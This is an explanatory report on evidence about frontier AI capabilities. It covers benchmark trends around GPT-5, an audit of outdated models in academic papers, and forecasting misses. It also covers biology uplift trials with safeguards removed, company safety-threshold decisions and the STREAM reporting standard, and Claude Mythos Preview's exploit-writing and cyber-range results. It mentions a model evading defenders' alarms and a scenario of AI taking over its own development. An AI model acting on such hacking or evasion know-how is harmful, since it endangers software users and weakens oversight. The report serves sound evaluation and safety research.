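GPT-5 was probably the best model available, but not by much. *AISN #61*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reported that it ranked first on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified and the Chatbot Arena, and had a markedly lower rate of hallucination. But Wildeford's *GPT-5* noted that the model was level with Google's and xAI's models on GPQA. On the harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, it scored 9.9%, against 16% for xAI's Grok 4.

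A narrow lead over rivals does not mean progress has slowed, because the rivals had been improving too. Projecting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with METR's original seven-month doubling time gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about 95 minutes. METR's estimate was higher, at 137 minutes, though its error bars include both figures. Wildeford found that GPT-5's FrontierMath result was in line with the trend.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI introduced later that year, support a similar conclusion. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. At the faster rate, the best score would have risen from o1-mini's 136.6 that month to about 149 in August 2025. At the slower rate, it would have reached about 142. GPT-5 scores 150. The agreement with the faster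 rate is partly circular, since Epoch AI included later models when calculating it, but GPT-5's score is far above what the slower rate would have produced.

Progress had sped up well before people began talking about a halt. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024.

### How a steady climb can look like a halt

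OpenAI released at least six other models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o, o1 and o3. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from launch day, describes a shift in the industry from giant leaps to incremental gains. Epoch AI's scores show how small the steps between leading models had become:

| Model | Release | ECI score | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | – |
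| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 4.0 |

GPT-4 scores 12.6 points more than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT, and the difference was obvious to almost everyone who used both. Scores rose 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but in smaller steps, each at most about half the size of the jump to GPT-4. GPT-5's gain over o3 was within the uncertainty of o3's score. Someone who had been paying for o3 could reasonably feel that little had changed, while someone who had used only GPT-4o was getting a reasoning model for the first time.

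The version number encouraged people to expect more, but OpenAI chooses it, and no measurement determines it. If OpenAI had released o1 as GPT-5 in December 2024, the same models would have been an impressive GPT-5 and, eight months later, a modest update. *GPT-5s Are Alive* notes that OpenAI described the various GPT-5 models as successors to particular earlier models. The reasoning model succeeded o3, but the press compared GPT-5's improvement with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

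Epoch AI looked at the benchmarks that people cared about in each period and found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the tests were different, so we can't tell from these gains which leap was bigger. Epoch AI itself calls the method naive.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that the claim that AI had hit a wall came from expectations raised by the long wait for GPT-5. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that GPT-5 was late because the project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity, and Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap two months later. People wanted more than two years of progress on launch day, but OpenAI had already released most of it.

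### What the sceptics got right

The delays are good evidence for part of the sceptics' case. OpenAI had made GPT-4 mainly by training a larger model on more data, and by 2025 that approach was getting expensive and no longer producing such large improvements. Most of the faster progress came from reasoning models, whose training favours checkable tasks, so an index made up of such tasks could rise faster than models' ability at everything else. METR found far shorter time horizons for using a computer screen and gave models low marks for research judgment, which fits that account. GPT-5's first place on SWE-bench Verified is also weaker evidence of progress now that OpenAI has found memorised answers and faulty tests in the benchmark.

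Marcus was also right to reject the comparison with a PhD-level expert, which OpenAI's test scores did not support.

But doubting an announcement requires much less evidence than concluding that a model lacks an ability. To doubt the announcement, a critic only has to show that the company's tests don't support its claim. Concluding that the ability is absent requires tests that would have detected it, run on the strongest model with good elicitation. A claim that progress has stopped also needs evidence about the trend, and in August 2025 the available evidence suggested that progress was continuing. A government would have been right to dismiss Altman's sales pitch, but unwise to cancel its preparations for more capable models because of a bad launch. Within four months Gemini 3 Pro had raised the index by another 4 points, and the proofs of open problems came the following year.

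### Old models in new papers

Academic studies are usually more careful than launch events, but they are slow, and the models they test are often out of date by the time anyone reads the results. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit published in May and revised in September, estimates how far behind these models are.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 with terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Claude". They used an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts of the 112,303 results. This left 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on an applied task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, and reported a numerical result. For the 12,668 papers with usable scores and dates, they compared the ECI score of the best model each paper tested with that of the best model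 available to the public on the day of the test.

The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 7.9 points below Claude Opus 4.5. At the rate the best score rose over the period, 10.45 points is about ten months of progress. About 17% of the papers tested the best model available.

The size of the gap depends heavily on two assumptions. Of the papers whose full text the researchers could check, 18.4% gave the date of the test. For the rest, the researchers assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. In the 746 usable papers that stated a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or between three and four months. These papers may not be typical, since people who report dates may also be more careful in choosing models.

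The second assumption is that papers that say only "ChatGPT" tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the 189 cases where the full text named the model, the audit had assumed a model that was too weak 119 times and never one that was too strong. If the researchers instead assume that each such paper used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time, the overall median falls to 2.21 points. Academic papers usually test weaker models than the best available, but how much weaker is much less certain.

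Gringras and Salahshoor also report that the gap widens by about 4 points a year, but the increase is not steady. The median was 12.6 points for papers from 2023, 2.2 for those from 2024 and 14.0 for those from 2025 onwards. Readers also have to allow for the wait before publication. The median rises to 14.8 points if we assume no delay between test and publication, so a typical new paper describes AI as it was more than a year earlier.

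### Missing settings and general claims

Many papers don't report how the researchers ran the model. Among those that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether reasoning was on. Among those whose model could use tools, 5.6% mentioned tool use in the full text. Only 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

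About half of the abstracts (52.5%) nevertheless drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general. Gringras and Salahshoor give an invented example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The researchers write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that AI fails at it, and a regulator cites the result. Everyone involved may have been honest, but the test settings were left out as the result was passed on.

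These figures come from an AI that read the papers, and two human coders checked a sample of its work. The coders agreed on a paper's main model less often than planned. The researchers' protocol required them to stop and revise the procedure, but they continued.

To show how separate omissions could add up, the researchers started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and worked through nine changes for the worse. For each change they estimated the fraction of the score that would remain, and then multiplied the fractions:

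remaining share = g₁ × g₂ × … × g₉ ≈ 0.12

Using a weaker scaffold keeps 53% of the score, removing tools keeps 69%, using a cheaper model keeps 88%, and reducing reasoning keeps 90%. Together, these four changes leave 29% of the original score. The other five reduce that to about 12%, so a score of 80.8% falls to 9.9%. Because the losses multiply, even nine changes that each keep 90% of the score would together leave only 39%.

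The result is an illustration and doesn't describe any actual paper. Multiplying the fractions is valid only if the nine changes act independently, but giving a model more time to reason may partly make up for a poor scaffold. Only three of the fractions come from direct measurements on the benchmark, and each of those comparisons also switched to an older model, so the formula attributes some of the effect of age to other changes. The starting score may also be too high, given OpenAI's findings about memorised answers. By the audit's main definition, 8.9% of eligible papers used a model at least 12 points behind, omitted settings, and made a general claim about AI without a human comparison.

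Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, so they can't say which conclusions a newer model would overturn. They also found no sign that papers with negative conclusions had tested older models than papers with positive ones. Still, if a model from 2023 could do something dangerous, the best models of 2026 very probably can too. If it failed, the result is little evidence of what the 2026 models can do, and a safety team that relies on it needs to repeat the test.

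### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

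| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
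| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts were mostly higher than other people's but still often too low, especially in mathematics. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make such advances, Marcus called the idea "pure fantasy".

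Todd attributes the misses partly to people expecting benchmark scores to rise in a straight line. Suppose a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. A straight line puts it at 12% two years later, but if it keeps doubling it reaches 64%. Early in 2025 it was also unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

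Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months. Todd puts the pace at 70 to 90% and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's own estimate of $225 billion in combined revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

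Todd is not a neutral judge. Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2030, and uses the review to defend that article against the charge of hype. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that existing trends alone would probably lead to something like artificial general intelligence in three to four years. Todd also chose which forecasts to include, and several of the misses have the same cause, so they are not independent evidence that forecasters are always too cautious. Still, most of the outcomes are public numbers that anyone can check, and the list includes misses that are embarrassing to Todd as well as to others.

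Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and it has had none. GDP and employment are therefore poor warning signs of dangerous capabilities, since they barely changed while models went from failing most of FrontierMath to proving famous conjectures.

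## Biology: test scores, safety thresholds and laboratory trials

Most people who might want to make a biological weapon lack the training to do it. Safety teams therefore want to know whether a model would let an untrained person carry out dangerous laboratory work that they could not do without it. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use substitutes ranging from exam questions to supervised laboratory work with harmless materials. These tests led to very different conclusions about the models of mid-2025.

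### From exam questions to the laboratory

The cheapest test to run is a set of knowledge questions that a computer can mark. Troubleshooting tests are closer to laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about how to fix problems in laboratory procedures. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on it, even on questions in the experts' own specialities (METR, 2026).

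Companies could previously point to test scores below those of experts to help rule out danger. Models now beat experts on most such tests, so METR considers the scores insufficient on their own. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and found that it exceeded every expert score on SecureBio's question-based tests. Its results on tasks it had to carry out itself were strong but less conclusive.

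Question sets still make up much of the evidence. Epoch AI found that automatically marked questions accounted for around 40% of the biological risk tests in Anthropic's model reports, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's.

A written-plan trial measures what people can do with a model. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

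*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and participants with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. These ratios don't show whether any of the participants' plans would have worked. A score 2.5 times as high could mean a rise from 10% to 25% of the marks, which would still leave a plan nearly useless, or from 38% to 95%, which might make it close to complete.

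Laboratory trials are the most realistic of these tests because a good plan can still fail when someone tries to carry it out. They are also slow, and those published before 2026 had at most ten participants.

### The safeguard decisions of 2025

Anthropic's safety policy requires stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model reaches a capability threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards on 22 May 2025, but wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them.

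The new safeguards included classifiers, programs that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related information. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop anyone stealing the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but the company had already started preparing because it expected that a model in the near future might require it.

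OpenAI's equivalent threshold, called High, is the ability to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that its models were close to reaching it. That August it treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025) and released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

Each company had found only that it could not rule out its model guiding a novice to a weapon, which requires much less evidence than showing that the model could. Suppose ten novices try a task with a model's help and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 26%, all ten would still fail about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the trial therefore rules out only success rates above 26%, and a far lower rate would be alarming if the task were making a weapon.

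It made sense for the companies to add safeguards without proof. Unnecessary safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientists, but a company can remove them later. Anthropic said it might do so if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Its decision is therefore much better evidence of Anthropic's uncertainty than of what Opus 4 could do.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group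 could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, the Gemini 2.5 series and o3, with safety classifiers switched off.

Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff gave them safety training and goals but no methods, so they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. Assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

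Nine participants completed the three core tasks, four with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The result does not show that AI helped, but it does not rule out a large benefit.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. At the 6.6% success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised that rate to about 12%.

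Participants with AI did get further on average. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. In the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

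Specialists and superforecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did, predicting success rates of 27% with it and 12% without. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that forecasters thought a future trial in which AI made novices five times as successful would be associated with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

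### Why the tests and the laboratory disagree

A study of computer-based tasks, using AI models of about the same age, had a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

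The age of the models can't explain the difference between the two studies. One explanation is that written tests don't measure the hardest part of laboratory work, which is carrying out the procedures. Much of that skill is tacit, learned through practice and demonstration rather than from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A novice may also be unable to tell when a model's answer is wrong, whereas an expert would notice and ask a better question. On this view, test scores greatly overstate the danger from novices.

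The other explanation is that the trial understated what AI could do, because the models gave bad advice or participants used them badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. But in the Active Site trial, participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more practice with the models might not have been enough.

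Stronger evidence for this second explanation comes from participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the DNA assembly task for SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original study recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

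Of the people who got as far as a workable plan, 41% (12 out of 29) therefore succeeded, compared with 21% (12 out of 56) on the original count. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even at that rate, about 35 would have failed, so better advice would have removed only part of the difficulty.

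Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. SecureBio scientists also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, a task that researchers had expected to depend heavily on hands-on skill, but very few completed the whole sequence.

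The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about the newer models of December 2026. But the test was easier than reality in some ways, because participants had a working laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

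Repeating the trial with current models would do the most to settle the disagreement. The first trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Staff time was the main obstacle, because four people worked on the trial for over a year. AI companies released four leading models while it was running.

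METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. If a trial revealed a danger, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model it already offered. This would not work for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall.

The newer human trials published so far have mostly used written plans. In 2026 Anthropic found that biologists with PhDs wrote significantly better plans with a model than with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam, Reflection's new model, with Kimi K3 to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models that people could already download.

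Graders looked for 14 elements that a successful plan would need. Reflection acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

OpenAI has also introduced tests that are closer to real research. Turner (2026) describes two of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, GPT-6.2 predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments, which it is unlikely to have seen in training because they are private. In the other, it works in a simulated laboratory. Neither test measures how much the model would help a novice.

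### Whether companies' reports support their conclusions

In 2025 critics argued that companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their conclusions about safety. Companies published high scores on dangerous-capability tests and said the model was safe enough, but often did not explain how the scores supported that judgement or what result would have changed it.

In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind concluded that the model did not yet consistently or completely help people through the most important steps towards a weapon. The company published scores on six chemistry and biology tests, but compared them only with those of earlier Gemini models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added human experts' scores to the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within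 the margin of error on the other three.

The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Google DeepMind's conclusion may also have been right, since participants in the Active Site trial could use Gemini 2.5 models and AI gave them no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. But the scores in the report supported that conclusion poorly, because a reader who compared them with the experts' results could reasonably have concluded the opposite.

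The choice of test format can hide progress. In OpenAI's report on o3, that model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the virology test. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, which requires every correct answer, not just one, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated. OpenAI had disclosed which format it used, but SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so readers at the time could not have known how much the format mattered.

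Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before publishing. They suggest that companies may have left out example questions because these could help an attacker, and details of elicitation because these could be commercially valuable. A company may also have good reason to weigh all the evidence together instead of setting one pass mark. To address the secrecy, they propose that an independent organisation see the full details and state publicly whether the company followed good practice.

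### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a common standard for these reports, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The name stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six groups:

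- **Threat:** which danger the test relates to, and what score would indicate or rule out a worrying ability.
- **Test design:** how many questions there are, and how people or programs mark them.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the company tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to get the best performance.
- **Results:** typical scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs.
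- **Comparison:** how human experts did, or why the company used a different comparison.
- **Interpretation:** what the company concluded, what would have changed its mind, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

STREAM assesses only how well a company reports its tests, so a dangerous model with a thorough report would score higher than a harmless model with a vague one.

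Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, which they chose because they were among the most detailed. The companies had written them before the standard existed. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

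At least one of the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, so the companies could improve by copying one another. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of how the company elicited the model's capabilities, or concrete conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. Without such conditions, outsiders can't tell whether any score would have led the company to judge the model dangerous.

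Some of the scoring required judgement, and all three assessors had helped write the standard. One of them, Luca Righetti, was also a senior author of the Active Site trial, so much of the evidence and many of the proposals for improving it come from a small group of researchers.

STREAM is voluntary, unlike the disclosure duties that some laws now impose. Reed and colleagues recommended it to developers in October 2025 but did not name any that had adopted it. Outside evaluators have begun to set rules for their own work. SecureBio follows principles based on the AI Evaluator Forum's separate standard, AEF-1, and published its report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI.

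## Claude Mythos Preview: testing a claim about hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release generally, largely because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Only selected organisations that maintain important software could use it, and only for security work. Outsiders can check a claim about hacking ability more easily than one about biological weapons, because a programmer can often confirm a reported flaw by running the program.

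Anthropic had been using the model for six weeks by then. Staff got an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. The partner programme, Project Glasswing, came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

Anthropic released its first public Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Fable 5 routes sensitive security questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Partners received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

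### What Anthropic claimed

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to do something the software should prevent.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could find security flaws by giving it a program and its source code on an isolated computer, asking it to look for a vulnerability and leaving it to work alone. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, and previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Security professionals reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sends the most serious reports for this review, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

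Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of some of their reports. A hash reveals nothing about a document, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it has not changed since April, which makes it hard to invent evidence later. The hashes did not help readers judge the thousands of flaws that had no hash.

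To test exploits, the team ran the model on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, got no higher than level three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully updated targets.

### The Firefox figure

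Mythos Preview's most criticised result was its 72% success rate at turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a forum post, calls a popular account of this figure "selective and misleading". The test left out important browser defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had since fixed. Without those two, the success rate fell to 4.4%. The post also argues that people should read launch documents as advertising, and suggests that Anthropic may have wanted to build excitement before selling shares to the public.

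The criticisms of the test are accurate and come from Anthropic's own system card. The researchers gave the model 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, and it made five attempts starting from each group. An attempt succeeded if the model ran its own code and copied a secret file. It did so in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4%. After the researchers removed the two flaws, the success rate was 4.4%, which corresponds to 11 attempts in 250.

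It matters little that Mozilla had fixed the flaws, because the researchers deliberately used an old version of the browser, and the next version fixed every flaw in the test. Because the model relied on two flaws, the 72% does not measure the share of Firefox flaws it can exploit. According to the system card, it exploited only four. But the model could use any of the crashes, whichever group it started from, so choosing the easiest was sensible, and a real attacker also needs only one flaw that works. The improvement over Opus 4.6 was large, since that model had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

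Mythos Preview also led Opus 4.6 without the two flaws. It at least partly succeeded in 85.2% of those attempts, compared with 7.6% for Opus 4.6, according to *Section 3*, a transcription of the system card's charts. Most of these successes were partial control of a crash, which is much less useful to an attacker than being able to run code.

The test's more serious weakness is that it lacked a real browser's defences, including a sandbox, a barrier that confines an attack to one part of the program. Carlini and colleagues say the model combined four flaws to get past a browser's sandbox in a separate case, but in April they gave no details that outsiders could check. The 72% therefore covers only one necessary stage of an attack on a Firefox user.

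Another question in the post is whether the model had seen the two flaws in training. The documents don't rule this out, and Carlini and colleagues found that the model referred to published instructions in a few tests on old Linux flaws. But memorization can't explain its success with flaws that nobody had reported.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the launch dramatic. That possible motive is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company, but it doesn't show how well the model hacks. One person who replied to the post pointed out that Anthropic had committed itself to specific evidence, so a false claim about every major operating system would soon be discovered.

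### The UK institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April, giving it permission to attack networks built for the test. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

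Each of these tasks tests a few skills in isolation. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks where an attacker has to complete a long series of steps across several computers. A range called The Last Ones imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computing part, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

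A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With only ten attempts each, that rise could easily be luck. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had finished it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview.

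AISI concluded in April that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, provided someone had already given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Missing defenders and small budgets

The ranges had no staff or software to detect intruders, and the model lost nothing by setting off an alarm. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, an attacker who would otherwise always succeed would succeed only about 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). Even a 2% chance at each step would stop nearly half of the attacks. The real chance differs from step to step, and a model with a reason to avoid attention might set off fewer alarms, so nobody can convert the scores into a success rate against real companies.

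A small computing budget causes the opposite error, an underestimate of the model's ability. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually limit how many a model may use. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised its score.

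When AISI estimates time horizons in hacking, it caps each task at 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth as many, so that it can compare new models with old ones. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Mythos Preview still completed all six of the longest tasks, which take experts at least eight hours, on every attempt. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Recent models also gain the most from extra tokens, so the cap may hide some of the growth over time.

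Anthropic's search for flaws suggests what a larger budget can buy. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If only one run in a thousand would find the flaw, a tester who paid for ten runs would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. A government or a well-funded criminal gang could easily afford a thousand runs.

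These two errors don't cancel out, because a larger budget would improve a model's results against the undefended range but would not show how the model performs when someone is watching the network.

### What maintainers and partners found

Mozilla reported that an early version of Mythos Preview had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, all fixed in version 150. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official advisory credited Claude with only three of its more than 40 entries, so many of the 271 were probably minor. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found all of them. That counts against the model having superhuman insight, but elite researchers are scarce and expensive, so few projects could hire one to find 271 flaws.

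Mozilla was nevertheless impressed by the quality of the reports. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla writes that a few months earlier, open-source projects mostly saw AI security reports as a nuisance because they looked plausible but wasted time.

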